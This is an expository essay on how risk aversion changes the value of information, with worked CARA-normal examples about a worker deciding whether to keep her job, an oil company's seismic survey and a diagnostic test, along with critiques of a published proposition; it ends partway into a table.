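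The corresponding result for investments appeared twelve years before Zeyu He's paper, in *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information* (Abbas, Bakır and colleagues, 2013). Two people with known initial wealth decide whether to accept an uncertain investment. If both would accept it or be indifferent without information, the more risk-averse person values perfect information more. The condition matters in the worker's case too, because the proof compares exploring with keeping the job. Once γ exceeds 0.1, she would no longer keep the job without exploring it, so keeping it unexplored is no longer the right alternative to compare with exploring.

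## At what point does more risk aversion make the information worth less?

The value of information rises with risk aversion for as long as the worker would keep her job without exploring it. The limit is the indifference level, at which the job and the offer are worth the same to her:

γ* = 2Δ/σ².

In the running example γ* is 0.1. If the units are thousands of dollars, a worker with this γ would pay about $4,300 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $10,000, which is cautious but plausible.

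Uncertainty affects γ* more than the gap does, because the formula squares σ. Doubling the gap to 10 doubles γ* to 0.2, while doubling σ to 20 cuts it to 0.025. A worker with γ = 0.05 therefore keeps the job when σ is 10 but leaves it without looking when σ is 20, although the job's mean payoff is still twice the offer.

### The value to someone who would leave

A worker with γ above 0.1 takes the offer unless something changes her mind. Learning that her job is worth less than 5 changes nothing, because she was leaving anyway. She benefits only in the other 69 per cent of cases, when she learns that she can safely stay. Exploring then gives her the 5 she would have had, plus X − 5 if that is positive. Under CARA the sure 5 drops out of the comparison, which leaves

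V(γ) = CE[max(X − m, 0)], for γ ≥ γ*.

In finance, max(X − m, 0) is the payoff of a call option, which here is the right to give up the offer in return for the job. The option's mean payoff is 6.98, because the worker stays in 69 per cent of cases and gains 10.1 on average when she does. A risk-neutral worker gains 1.98 on average from exploring. The difference is the gap of 5, the mean payoff that a worker gives up by leaving without exploring.

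Information therefore raises the mean payoff of a worker with γ = 0.2 by three and a half times as much as it raises a risk-neutral worker's. But the offer is riskless, and exploring adds risk. She deducts a risk premium of 3.41 from the 6.98 gain in her mean payoff, so the most she would pay for the information is 3.57. The insurance effect has changed sign because exploring adds risk for someone who would otherwise leave, whereas it reduces risk for someone who would otherwise stay.

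The exact formula needs little new work. Exploring leads to the same payoff whatever the default, so the expected utility from exploring is the expression already derived for people who would stay. The only change is that we now subtract m instead of the certainty equivalent of the job, which multiplies the expression inside the logarithm by exp(γm). The result is

V(γ) = −(1/γ) ln[Φ(−Δ/σ) + exp(−γΔ + γ²σ²/2) Φ(Δ/σ − γσ)], for γ ≥ γ*.

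With γ = 0.2, the exponent is −1 + 2 = 1 and Φ(0.5 − 2) is 0.067, so the second term is 2.718 × 0.067 = 0.182. Adding Φ(−0.5) = 0.309 gives 0.490. Its logarithm is −0.713, and multiplying that by −5 gives 3.57. Bickel derives the same expression, which is the second case of the formula for perfect information.

### Why the value falls towards zero

The gamble max(X − m, 0) is the same for every worker. A more risk-averse person has a lower certainty equivalent for any given gamble, so above γ* the value of information falls as γ rises.

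The formula also gives the speed of the fall. As γ grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero, and the bracket approaches Φ(−Δ/σ), the chance that the job is worse than the offer. The value therefore approaches

(1/γ) ln[1/Φ(−Δ/σ)],

which is 1.18/γ in the running example. At γ = 1 this gives 1.18, against an exact value of 1.06, and at γ = 2 it gives 0.59, against 0.56. An extremely cautious worker's utility flattens so quickly that she hardly distinguishes between gaining 10 and gaining 20. She cares mostly about the 31 per cent chance that she will pay the fee and gain nothing.

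The value never quite reaches zero. Before the fee, exploring cannot leave her with less than the offer and will probably leave her with more, so she would always accept a small enough fee.

### The shape of the curve

The table lists certainty equivalents for the running example. The job column gives what the job is worth to her if she keeps it without looking.

| γ | Job | Default | Exploring, before the fee | Value of information |
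|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 (stay) | 11.98 | 1.98 |
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 7.5 (stay) | 10.76 | 3.26 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 (indifferent) | 9.83 | 4.83 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 5 (leave) | 8.57 | 3.57 |
| 0.5 | −15 | 5 (leave) | 6.92 | 1.92 |
| 1 | −40 | 5 (leave) | 6.06 | 1.06 |

Exploring loses value as γ increases because its payoff is always uncertain. Up to γ = 0.1, the job loses value faster, so the difference between exploring and the job widens. Beyond 0.1, the worker has a default that does not lose value, so the difference between exploring and the default narrows.

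The peak is a sharp corner. Raising γ from 0.09 to 0.1 adds 0.33 to the value of information, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.11 takes away 0.16. At the corner itself, the exponent in both formulas is zero and Φ(Δ/σ − γ*σ) equals Φ(−Δ/σ), so both give

V(γ*) = −(1/γ*) ln[2Φ(−Δ/σ)].

Here that is −10 × ln(0.617) = 4.83. Bickel's oil company would reach the peak at a risk tolerance of $20 million. Its actual risk tolerance is $100 million, so it would have to become five times as risk-averse before further risk aversion made information about the well less valuable. At the peak it would pay up to $9.66 million for perfect information, compared with $4.90 million now.

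The value of information falls back to the risk-neutral benchmark of 1.98 near γ = 0.48. A worker that risk-averse would pay about 8.6 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 10. In this example, then, information is worth less to a risk-averse worker than to a risk-neutral one only if her risk aversion is extreme. The value starts to fall at a much lower γ.

If the fee for exploring is 3, only workers with γ between about 0.04 and 0.27 pay it. Less cautious workers keep the job and more cautious ones take the offer, both without exploring. No one explores if the fee is above 4.83. If it is below 1.98, all workers explore except those with γ above some cutoff.

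If the offer pays 10, the gap closes and the rising part of the curve disappears. γ* is then zero, and any risk aversion makes the information less valuable. According to Bickel, Mehrez proved in 1985 that a risk-averse person never pays more for perfect information than a risk-neutral one if the risky option's mean is no higher than the sure amount.

### Comparing people on opposite sides of the peak

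The fall in the value of information above γ* does not depend on CARA utility or the normal distribution. Abbas and colleagues prove that if two people would both reject an uncertain investment without information, the more risk-averse one values information about it less. Together with their result for people who would both accept, this covers any two people who would make the same choice without information.

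This result does not cover two people with different defaults. In that case, the more risk-averse person may pay either more or less for the information. A worker with γ = 0.05 would pay 3.26, less than a worker with γ = 0.2 (3.57) but more than one with γ = 0.5 (1.92).

Bleichrodt and colleagues answer this question for their medical test by varying the probability of disease. Treatment narrows the range of possible health outcomes, so the more risk-averse of two patients accepts it at a lower probability. She values the test more than the other patient does if both would refuse treatment without it, but less if the disease is common enough that both would accept. In the second case, the test benefits only the healthy, who were already better off, so it widens the range of outcomes. Between the two patients' thresholds for accepting treatment, there is exactly one probability at which they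 value the test equally.

A better offer makes the safer choice more attractive to workers, as a higher probability of disease does for patients. The workers with γ = 0.05 and γ = 0.2 value the job at 7.5 and 0. If the offer is below 0, both stay by default, and the more cautious worker would pay more to explore. If it is above 7.5, both leave by default, and she would pay less. They would pay the same amount when the offer is about 5.4. At an offer of 6, the more cautious worker would pay 3.21 and the other 3.69.

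According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, Eeckhoudt, Lebrun and Sailly showed in 1985, long before the recent work on search, that greater risk aversion can reduce the demand for diagnostic information under CARA utility, and later studies found the same inverse U-shape in other special cases.

### Indifference and the value of information

Delquié (2008), in *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference*, gives a more general reason to expect the peak where it is. If a person strongly prefers one option before learning anything, only dramatic news will make her switch, but if she is indifferent, any relevant news can settle the choice. Delquié proves that the gain in expected utility from an information source is greatest at indifference and declines as the preference for one option strengthens. This holds under quite general conditions for any utility function, level of wealth and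 background risk. The highest price she would pay for the information follows the same pattern if her utility is linear or, with a restriction, exponential.

In the example, a worker with γ = 0.05 values the job at 7.5. While the offer is below 7.5, her default is to stay. Raising the offer then increases the payoff from exploring in the cases where she leaves and doesn't change her default payoff, so information becomes more valuable. Once the offer passes 7.5, her default is to take it. Each further unit raises her default payoff by a full unit but raises the payoff from exploring only in the cases where she leaves, so information becomes less valuable. The value of information peaks at an offer of 7.5, where it is 4.40. For a worker with γ = 0.2, it peaks at an offer of 0, where it is 5.74.

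This comparison differs from the one in the table, which fixes the offer and varies the person. Both peaks occur when γ = 2Δ/σ², but Delquié's theorem about utility gains does not by itself establish the peak in γ, because different people's utility gains have no common unit. That peak follows from the price rising with γ below the indifference level and falling above it.

People with equally strong preferences can differ in how much they would pay for the information. A risk-neutral worker who prefers the job to the offer by 5 would pay 1.98, while a worker with γ = 0.2 who prefers the offer to the job by 5 would pay 3.57.

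De Lara and Gossner reach a similar conclusion about indifference by a different method. In their model, information is worth most when it breaks a tie between actions that were all optimal beforehand. In that case, the average distance between a person's beliefs before and after the news is a suitable measure of its value.

### The claim that the value always grows

In Proposition 3 of the paper on search, Zeyu He claims that learning about the status quo is worth more to a person with CARA utility than to a risk-neutral one, and that the difference increases with both γ and σ. The proposition sets no upper limit on γ. In the running example, the value stops growing at γ = 0.1 and falls below the risk-neutral benchmark at about γ = 0.48.

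The proof wrongly assumes that the status quo is the default no matter how risk-averse the person is. It calculates the certainty equivalent of the status quo but does not show that it stays above the value of the alternative as risk aversion rises.

As a result, the proof measures the gain from exploring over keeping the job at every γ, including those at which the worker would rather leave. Above γ*, this gain has two parts:

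CE[max(X, m)] − (μ₀ − γσ²/2) = V(γ) + (γσ²/2 − Δ).

The last bracket is what the worker gains by taking the offer instead of the job, which she can do without exploring. At γ = 0.5, Zeyu He's measure is about 21.9, of which 20 comes from leaving the job and only 1.92 from the information. At γ = 1, it is 46.1, of which 45 comes from leaving and about 1.1 from the information. The part from leaving grows by 0.5 for every 0.01 increase in γ, so the measure keeps growing while the value of information declines.

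The difference could lead a worker to decide badly. Suppose exploring costs 10 and she has γ = 0.5. A measure of 21.9 suggests she should explore. If she does, her certainty equivalent is 6.92 − 10 = −3.08, but taking the offer would have given her 5.

The figure of 21.9 would be right for workers who receive no offer until they apply and interview, because their only alternative to exploring is to keep the job they have. Search gives these workers an exit as well as information, and very cautious workers in risky jobs may search hard for that reason. Zeyu He's model does not include this value of access to the alternative. In that model, a person who does not explore still chooses between the two options based on their means, so the alternative is open to her from the start.

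A second possible defence comes from the medical work. Bleichrodt and colleagues distinguish between the ex ante value of a test, which comes only from better treatment decisions, and its ex post value, which also counts the removal of the patient's uncertainty. They prove that the ex post value always increases with risk aversion. But Zeyu He takes the ex ante approach, comparing certainty equivalents before the person learns anything, and the ex ante value can fall as risk aversion increases.

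### Where the proposition holds

For a normally distributed status quo and a known alternative, the value of information grows with γ up to γ* = 2Δ/σ². It remains above the benchmark up to a second, higher level of γ, which has no simple formula but is easy to find numerically. The table shows both levels for the running example and for two other values of σ, with the gap still at 5.

| σ | Benchmark | Value at the peak | γ at the peak | γ at which the value returns to the benchmark |
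|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 2.87 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 4.83 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 5.73 | 8.80 | 0.025 | 0.09 |

Greater uncertainty shrinks both ranges. This is awkward for Zeyu He's theory, in which the motive to explore is strongest when uncertainty about the status quo is high, because a mildly risk-averse person would already have left under those conditions. A worker with γ = 0.1 would pay more than twice as much for the information as a risk-neutral worker when σ = 10, but less than a risk-neutral worker when σ = 20.

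Risk aversion also has less effect relative to the benchmark when uncertainty is high. The peak value is nearly seven times the benchmark with σ = 5, but about one and a half times with σ = 20. With little uncertainty, a risk-neutral worker is fairly sure that she should stay, so the information is of little use to her. It is very useful to a much more cautious worker, who finds it hard to choose between the two options.

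The claim about σ also fails, because the value of the information can rise and then fall as uncertainty grows. A worker with γ = 0.5 would pay 0.04 for the information when σ is 2, 2.52 when it is 5, 1.92 when it is 10 and 1.64 when it is 20. Without the information, she would stay when σ is 2 and leave at the three higher values. As σ rises from 5 to 20, she stands to gain more if the job turns out well, but the chance that she will pay the fee and leave anyway rises from 16 to 40 per cent. At her level of risk aversion, the second effect is larger. Delquié argues that one should generally expect the value of information to rise and then fall in this way when a feature of the decision changes.

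For a less risk-averse worker, greater uncertainty can keep raising the value of information even after she would no longer keep the job by default. With γ = 0.05, that switch happens at a σ of about 14, but the value rises from 3.26 at σ = 10 to 7.4 at σ = 20 and 8.5 at σ = 30.

The appendix that Zeyu He cites for numerical support includes no calculations with risk aversion. A simulation of CARA agents who each chose the better default would have shown the value of information falling once γ passed the indifference level.

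The error has little effect on the rest of the paper, because Zeyu He assumes a risk-neutral person in the main model and does not use Proposition 3 to derive the later results on signalling, attention and welfare.

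## Does it matter which option is uncertain?

In the running example, the worker already holds the uncertain option, and the offer has a known value. In many other decisions, a person has something familiar and safe and is considering a new project of uncertain value. The value of information is still CE[max(X, m)] minus the certainty equivalent of the default, and this expression does not depend on which option the person already holds.

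### A safe job and an uncertain project

Suppose the worker's present job pays a certain 10, and she could leave it for a start-up whose payoff X is normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 10. The status quo is again better by 5 on average. There is a 31 per cent chance that the start-up pays more than her present job, so a risk-neutral worker would pay 1.98 to learn X, the same as the benchmark in the running example.

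A risk-averse worker would pay less. She keeps the job by default at every γ, so without information her payoff is certain. Exploring adds the gamble max(X − 10, 0), which pays nothing 69 per cent of the time. She would pay 1.62 for it if γ = 0.05, 1.36 if γ = 0.1 and 1.02 if γ = 0.2. The value only falls as γ rises. The stranger who bought the put on the worker's job for cash was buying this same gamble, so the first two prices match what the stranger would pay.

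Mehrez (1985), in *The Effect of Risk Aversion on the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, proved the general result that Bickel cites: a risk-averse person never pays more than a risk-neutral one if the project has no positive expected gain. A short argument shows why. Let w be the person's wealth if she turns the project down, and let M be her gain from exploring, which is the project's net payoff if that is positive and zero otherwise. The highest fee p that she would pay solves

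E[u(w + M − p)] = u(w).

Since u is concave, the left-hand side is at most u(w + E[M] − p), so p cannot exceed E[M]. A risk-neutral person, who also rejects the project by default, would pay exactly E[M]. This argument does not assume CARA utility or a normal distribution.

Investors can be in the same position. Kihlstrom's (2022) survey *Risk Aversion and the Value of Information for Investors* discusses models by Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano in which uninformed investors bear no risk. Buying information is then a risky investment, and more risk-averse investors value it less.

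The answer changes if the project is attractive. Suppose the safe job pays 5 and the start-up has a mean of 10. These are the numbers from the running example with the labels swapped, so every result from the last two sections still holds, including the peak at γ = 0.1.

Which option the worker already holds can matter indirectly, because switching is often costly. If leaving her job costs 2, she should subtract 2 from the value of the start-up before comparing it with the job. This changes the gap between the two options and may change her default, but after the adjustment it makes no further difference which one is the status quo.

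### Comparing the gambles with and without information

In a choice between a sure thing and a gamble, the result therefore depends on whether the person would take the gamble without further information. Abbas and colleagues state their theorem in these terms, for two people who would both accept or both reject an uncertain investment. It makes no difference whether accepting means keeping an old commitment or starting a new one.

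Their result for people who would reject also covers what they call partition information, which reveals only that the outcome lies in some range or group, but their result for people who would accept does not. Suppose a project gains 30 with probability 0.65, loses 2 with probability 0.3 and loses 20 with probability 0.05, compared with a safe job. Workers with γ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1 would both accept it unseen. They would pay 4.26 and 6.98 for perfect information, so the more cautious worker would pay more. If an adviser could say only whether the small loss will happen, they would pay 1.06 and 0.90, so the more cautious worker would pay less. That worker worries mostly about losing 20, which the adviser cannot rule out and which the fee makes slightly worse.

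A broader rule comes from work on farmers. A farmer must decide how much to plant before she knows the price at harvest, and a perfect price forecast would let her plant more in good years and less in bad ones. Blair and Romano (1988), in *The influence of attitudes toward risk on the value of forecasting*, gave conditions under which a risk-averse producer would pay less for such a forecast than a risk-neutral one. Chalfant, Finkelshtain and Gray (1989), in *The Competitive Firm's Willingness to Pay for Information*, explain that the farmer's profit is still uncertain when she buys the forecast, because she knows it will be accurate but not what price it will predict.

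Chalfant and colleagues extend the result to any two degrees of risk aversion. At the highest fee a farmer would pay for information, she is indifferent between her informed profits after the fee and her uninformed profits. If the informed profits are more spread out, a more risk-averse farmer would pay less than she would, and if they are less spread out, a more risk-averse farmer would pay more. Lawrence, in *Attitude towards risk, prospect variability, and the value of imperfect information*, explains that perfect information makes this comparison easier because people who know the truth all choose alike, whatever their attitude to risk, so everyone faces the same gamble when informed.

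The worker's case fits the rule, since exploring narrows her range of payoffs only if she would otherwise keep the uncertain job.

Chalfant and colleagues also question the fixed fee. If the seller of the forecast is risk-neutral and the farmer is not, both can do better with a fee that depends on the price the forecast reveals. The best such contract leaves the farmer with a constant income and the seller with all the risk. The farmer's total gain is then the mean informed payoff less the certainty equivalent of her default, which Bleichrodt and colleagues call the "ex post" value of a test. Chalfant and colleagues conclude that willingness to pay always increases with risk aversion.

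The increase comes entirely from the risk in the default. In the running example, the worker's gain under such a contract would be 11.98 − 7.5 = 4.48 at γ = 0.05, and 6.98 at γ = 0.1. For any γ above 0.1, she takes the sure offer by default and her gain stays at 6.98. The worker with the safe job and the unattractive start-up would gain 1.98 at every γ. The contract combines insurance with information, and Chalfant and colleagues acknowledge that moral hazard may make it hard for a seller to finance the contract.

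### A diagnostic test

The rule can apply even when both options are uncertain. In the medical-test model of Bleichrodt and colleagues, treatment and no treatment are both gambles. Without treatment, the patient's health is h₁ if she is healthy and h₀ if she is sick. Treatment raises a sick patient's health by b and lowers a healthy patient's by c, but a treated healthy patient is still better off than a treated sick one. Health can be measured in quality-adjusted life years.

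Let h₁ = 10, h₀ = 0, b = 4 and c = 2.

| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Treatment | 4 | 8 |

Treatment is the safer option here, even though its side effects may make doing nothing look more cautious. Treatment leaves the patient with 4 or 8, while doing nothing leaves her with 0 or 10, so treatment helps most in the worst case.

Without a test, the patient accepts treatment if the probability of disease, p, is above a threshold:

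p̂ = [u(h₁) − u(h₁ − c)] / ([u(h₀ + b) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₁) − u(h₁ − c)]).

The numerator is the utility a healthy patient loses from treatment, and the denominator adds the utility a sick patient gains. For a risk-neutral patient the threshold is c/(b + c), which is one third. Under CARA utility with γ = 0.2, a healthy patient loses 0.067 in utility and a sick patient gains 0.551, so the threshold is 0.067/0.617, or about 0.11. The benefit is twice the harm in units of health but more than eight times the harm in utility, because it comes when the patient's health is lowest.

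Suppose that p is 0.05 and a perfect test becomes available. The test's value to a patient is the amount of health the patient would give up to have it. Neither patient would accept treatment without the test, so it matters only if it finds the disease. It raises average health by 0.05 × 4 = 0.20, which is its value to the risk-neutral patient. The patient with γ = 0.2 also values the reduction in risk, because the test replaces a gamble between 0 and 10 with one between 4 and 10. Her risk premium falls from 0.89 to 0.25, so she would give up 0.20 + 0.64 = 0.84 for the test.

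At p = 0.5, both patients would accept treatment without the test, so the test changes their choice only if it clears them. It raises average health by 0.5 × 2 = 1.00, which is its value to the risk-neutral patient. But it raises only the better outcome, from 8 to 10, and the worse one stays at 4. This wider gap raises the risk premium of the patient with γ = 0.2 from 0.39 to 0.85, so she would give up only 0.54 for the test.

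| Probability of disease | Risk-neutral patient: default | Value of test | Patient with γ = 0.2: default | Value of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No treatment | 0.20 | No treatment | 0.84 |
| 0.11 | No treatment | 0.43 | Indifferent | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | No treatment | 0.80 | Treatment | 1.19 |
| 0.33 | Indifferent | 1.33 | Treatment | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | Treatment | 1.00 | Treatment | 0.54 |

Each patient values the test most when her probability of disease is at her own threshold. Below the threshold, a higher probability makes the test more likely to lead to treatment she would otherwise have missed, while above it, a higher probability makes the test less likely to spare her unnecessary treatment. Bleichrodt and colleagues prove this for risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking patients.

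The two patients' values cross at a single probability, about 0.26 in this example. Bleichrodt and colleagues say that the crossing lies below the midpoint of the thresholds if the less risk-averse patient is still somewhat risk-averse, and exactly at the midpoint if she is risk-neutral. The example contradicts this, because the crossing is above the midpoint of 0.22. Their argument relies on the slopes of the two curves, but the curves also start from different heights. This does not affect the proof that the curves cross only once.

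### When neither job is certain

The disease determined both of the patient's possible outcomes, but a worker comparing two jobs usually faces a separate uncertainty about each. Let her present job pay X₁ and the offer pay X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent and normally distributed with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Here, exploring reveals both payoffs, and she takes the better one.

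To find her expected utility, consider the cases in which X₁ is the larger. As in the earlier derivations, completing the square turns exp(−γx) times the density of X₁ into exp(−γC₁) times a normal density whose mean is lower by γσ₁². Here C₁ = μ₁ − γσ₁²/2 is the certainty equivalent of the job. What remains is the probability that a variable with this lower mean exceeds X₂. The difference between them has mean μ₁ − γσ₁² − μ₂ and standard deviation s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²). The cases in which X₂ is the larger work in the same way, so

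E[u(max(X₁, X₂))] = −exp(−γC₁) Φ((μ₁ − μ₂ − γσ₁²)/s) − exp(−γC₂) Φ((μ₂ − μ₁ − γσ₂²)/s).

Statisticians and engineers know this expression in another form. *On the distribution of the maximum of bivariate normal random variables* (Kella, 1986) gives an explicit formula for general means and variances. *Exact Distribution of the Max/Min of Two Gaussian Random Variables* (Nadarajah and Kotz, 2008) presents it to designers of digital circuits, who need it because a step that requires two signals starts when the later one arrives. *Deep Least Squares Monte Carlo methods for the valuation of variable annuities* (2026) applies it to a savings contract that pays the larger of an investment account's value and a guaranteed amount.

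The value of information has a simpler form. Suppose that the worker would keep the job by default, and let D = C₁ − C₂ be the amount by which she prefers it. A little algebra shows that μ₁ − μ₂ − γσ₁² equals D − γs²/2. Converting expected utility to money and subtracting C₁ then gives

V = −(1/γ) ln[Φ(D/s − γs/2) + exp(γD) Φ(−D/s − γs/2)].

If she would take the offer by default, the formula is the same with D = C₂ − C₁. The value of learning therefore depends only on γ, the strength of her preference D, and the uncertainty s about the difference between the options. It decreases with D and increases with s. When the offer is certain and γ = 0.05, D is 2.5 and s is 10, so the formula gives 3.26, as before.

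As risk aversion rises, D changes at a rate of half the difference between the two variances. If the default is the riskier option, a more risk-averse worker prefers it less strongly, which raises the value of information. If the default is the safer option, she prefers it more strongly, which lowers the value of information. In the table, the job has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, the offer has a mean of 5, and the uncertainty about the offer varies.

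| γ | Offer certain | Offer's standard deviation 10 | Offer's standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 3.49 | 6.64 |
| 0.05 | 3.26 | 4.27 | 5.86 |
| 0.1 | 4.83 | 5.11 | 5.54 |
| 0.2 | 3.57 | 6.95 | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 13.2 | 7.17 |

When the two options are equally risky, the worker prefers her job to the offer by 5 at every γ. She never switches to the offer by default, so the value of learning no longer peaks and instead keeps rising with γ. The two jobs are unlikely to both be terrible, and a very cautious worker will pay a lot to avoid being stuck in a terrible one.

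With the riskier offer, the job is both better on average and safer. Slight risk aversion then lowers the value of learning, as it does for someone with a safe default. But the job still carries risk, and at high γ the worker's fear of a bad outcome there outweighs her growing dislike of the offer. The value falls to a minimum of about 5.47 near γ = 0.15 and then rises.

When both options are uncertain, the useful comparison is between the riskiness of the default and that of the payoff from exploring, not just between the two options. For a slightly risk-averse person, this means comparing variances. If the two options have equal means, the payoff from exploring, max(X₁, X₂), has a variance of about 0.34 times the sum of the two options' variances. She would choose the safer option by default, and she would pay more to explore than a risk-neutral person if that option's standard deviation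 is more than about 72 per cent of the other's. Below that, she would pay less. In the extreme case of a completely safe default, even slight risk aversion lowers the value of exploring.

### Risks that come along with either choice

People also carry risks that have nothing to do with the decision. The worker's husband may have an uncertain income Z, which she will share whether she stays or leaves. If Z is independent of the job, CARA utility makes it irrelevant, because

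E[exp(−γ(X + Z))] = E[exp(−γX)] × E[exp(−γZ)].

The second factor multiplies the expected utility of staying, leaving and exploring, so all three certainty equivalents change by the certainty equivalent of Z. The value of information therefore stays at 3.26 for a worker with γ = 0.05. This holds for any distribution of Z with a finite certainty equivalent. The earlier result about savings is the special case in which Z is a known amount.

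With other utility functions, an independent risk can matter. Bleichrodt and colleagues cite Felder and Mayrhofer, who added a second illness to the testing problem. They considered patients who become more cautious about the risks they control when they also face one they cannot control. For these patients, risk aversion had a stronger effect, making them more willing to test at low prevalence and less willing at high prevalence.

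Independence is essential even under CARA. Suppose the husband works for the same firm, and his income has a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.5 with the value of her job. The covariance is 50, so staying carries an additional risk premium of 50γ. At γ = 0.05, this cancels the remaining 2.5 by which she preferred the job, leaving her indifferent, and the value of information rises from 3.26 to 4.40. At γ = 0.1, she was already indifferent, so the shared risk makes her prefer the offer by 5, and the value of information falls from 4.83 to 2.72. If the correlation is −0.5, her job partly insures the household against his bad years. This makes staying more attractive, and at γ = 0.05 the value of information falls to 2.34.

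Eeckhoudt, Godfroid and Gollier (2001), in *Multiple risks and the value of information*, studied the value of information for people who face several risks. Eeckhoudt, Thomas and Treich (2011), in *Correlated risks and the value of information*, studied someone who faces two correlated risks and can learn about only one. Using a simple example, they show that a strong correlation, positive or negative, often makes the information more valuable, as one would expect, because news about one risk is also news about the other. They also show that other factors can work against this effect.

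In the couple's case, one such factor is the correlation between the worker's job and her husband's income. When she learns about her job, she also learns something about his income, but she can't act on that information. The correlation therefore affects the value of learning only by changing how risky it is to stay.

Correlation can also reduce the value of information when the two risks are the options themselves. Suppose a risk-neutral worker can learn only about her present job, and the values of the job and the offer each have a standard deviation of 10. If the two are independent, the information is worth the usual 1.98. If both depend on the health of the same industry and have a correlation of 0.5, it is worth only 0.42, because bad news about her job is also bad news about the offer and gives her less reason to move. With a correlation of −0.5, bad news about the job is good news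 about the offer, and the information is worth 3.81.

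## What if exploration reveals only part of the truth, or takes time?

In every case so far, a person who explores immediately learns exactly what an option is worth, for a fixed fee. Workers rarely learn this way. The worker can ask a former colleague, who may be wrong, or she can stay another year and see, but then she has to live through that year whether it is good or bad.

### A noisy signal

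Let S be what the colleague tells her, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. S and the job's value X are jointly normal with correlation ρ, which is 1 if the information is perfect and 0 if it is useless. Hearing S moves the worker's estimate of the job's value from μ₀ to μ₀ + ρσS and reduces the variance from σ² to σ²(1 − ρ²). If ρ = 0.5, three quarters of the variance remains.

A risk-averse worker still dislikes that remaining variance, so the job is now worth

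μ₀ + ρσS − γσ²(1 − ρ²)/2

to her. This is the posterior certainty equivalent. In the running example, with γ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, it is 8.125 + 5S. She takes the offer of 5 if S is below −0.625, which happens 27 per cent of the time. A risk-neutral worker needs worse news, an S below −1, and leaves 16 per cent of the time.

The value of the signal follows from the perfect-information case. Before she hears anything, her posterior certainty equivalent is a normal variable with mean μ₀ − γσ²(1 − ρ²)/2 and standard deviation ρσ. The colleague's account is therefore worth as much as perfect information about a substitute job with that mean and that standard deviation. The substitute has the same certainty equivalent as the real job, because its lower mean and its own risk premium together take off γσ²/2. Her default and the strength of her preference for it, D, therefore stay the same, and only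 the amount of uncertainty that the news resolves is smaller. The formula for two uncertain jobs applies with s = ρσ:

V = −(1/γ) ln[Φ(D/s − γs/2) + exp(γD) Φ(−D/s − γs/2)].

Bickel published an equivalent formula in 2008, written as two cases, one for each default.

### The seismic survey

In Bickel's example, an oil company can buy a seismic survey for $2 million before deciding whether to drill. The company's geophysicist thinks the results have a correlation of 0.5 with the value of the well. Bickel describes two tempting arguments about the survey's value. One is that perfect information is worth about $4 million, well above the survey's cost, so the survey must be worthwhile. The other is that the survey is half as good as perfect information, so it is worth about $2 million and the company breaks even.

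Both arguments overvalue the survey. The well's standard deviation is 20, so with ρ = 0.5, s is 10. To a risk-neutral company, the survey is worth about $0.83 million (Bickel's rounding gives 0.84), or 21 per cent of the $3.96 million that perfect information would be worth. For the risk-averse company, D is 8, the well's mean of 10 less a risk premium of 2. The survey is then worth $1.26 million, or 26 per cent of the $4.90 million for perfect information. Risk aversion raises the survey's value by about half, but it is still worth less than it costs.

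The survey's value rises more than proportionally with its accuracy. If ρ rose by a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.625, the survey would be worth 80 per cent more to a risk-neutral company and 65 per cent more to the risk-averse one, which would then find it just worth buying.

Bickel also says that no attitude to risk could justify the original survey, because it would never be worth more than $1.86 million, but this is a slip. The survey's value relative to perfect information peaks at 46 per cent, when the company is indifferent about drilling, at a risk tolerance of $20 million. Perfect information is then worth $9.66 million, so the survey is worth $4.40 million. A formula in Bickel's own footnote gives the same figure. Companies with a risk tolerance between roughly $12 million and $44 million should pay the $2 million for the survey. More risk-tolerant companies should drill without it, and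 more cautious ones should neither buy it nor drill.

### Between ρ and ρ²

A person who is risk-neutral or risk-averse never values the signal at more than ρ times the value of perfect information. Dividing the formula by s shows that V/s depends only on D/s and γs. Moving from perfect information to a signal multiplies s by ρ, which raises D/s and lowers γs. If each of these changes lowers V/s, then V must fall by a larger proportion than s.

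A higher D/s lowers V/s because the news has to be more extreme, relative to its usual size, before it changes her choice. A lower γs also lowers V/s. To see why, take two equally risky, independent jobs, so that D does not depend on γ. Let U be the average of their payoffs, and let W be half the default job's payoff minus half the other's. Staying with the default pays U + W, and the better job pays U + |W|. U is independent of W, so under CARA it drops out, and the information is worth whatever she would pay to turn W into |W|. That trade removes bad outcomes, and the distribution functions of W and of |W| minus any fee cross only once, so a more risk-averse person pays more for it.

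The ratio equals ρ only for someone who is both risk-neutral and indifferent, a case that Bickel credits to Fatti and colleagues (1987). For people who enjoy risk, the ratio can exceed ρ.

The number ρ² is the share of the variance that the signal removes. At indifference, D is zero and the formula reduces to −(1/γ) ln[2Φ(−γs/2)]. When γs is small, this is close to 0.4s, which is proportional to ρ. When γs is large, it approaches γs²/8, which is proportional to ρ², because a very cautious person who is indifferent between the options values news mainly for the variance it removes. The ratio of the signal's value to the value of full information falls only slowly towards ρ² as the gap grows. With ρ = 0.5, the ratio at indifference is 0.46 when the gap is half a standard deviation and 0.32 when the gap is four, still above ρ² = 0.25.

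The ratio can fall well below ρ² away from indifference. Bickel calculates that if a risk-neutral person has at least a 73 per cent chance of being right without information, a signal of any accuracy is worth less than ρ² times the value of perfect information. Bickel therefore suggests ρ² as a reasonable upper limit in practice, although the cautious companies near indifference are exceptions.

### The peak stays put and the fall is steeper

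Because a signal does not change the default, the indifference level is still γ* = 2Δ/σ². Below it, a rise in γ weakens her preference for the job, and both the higher γ and the weaker preference make news more valuable. Above it, a rise in γ makes the job worth less to her after every possible S, so news that might persuade her to keep it is worth less. The table gives the values in the running example.

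| γ | Perfect information | Signal with ρ = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
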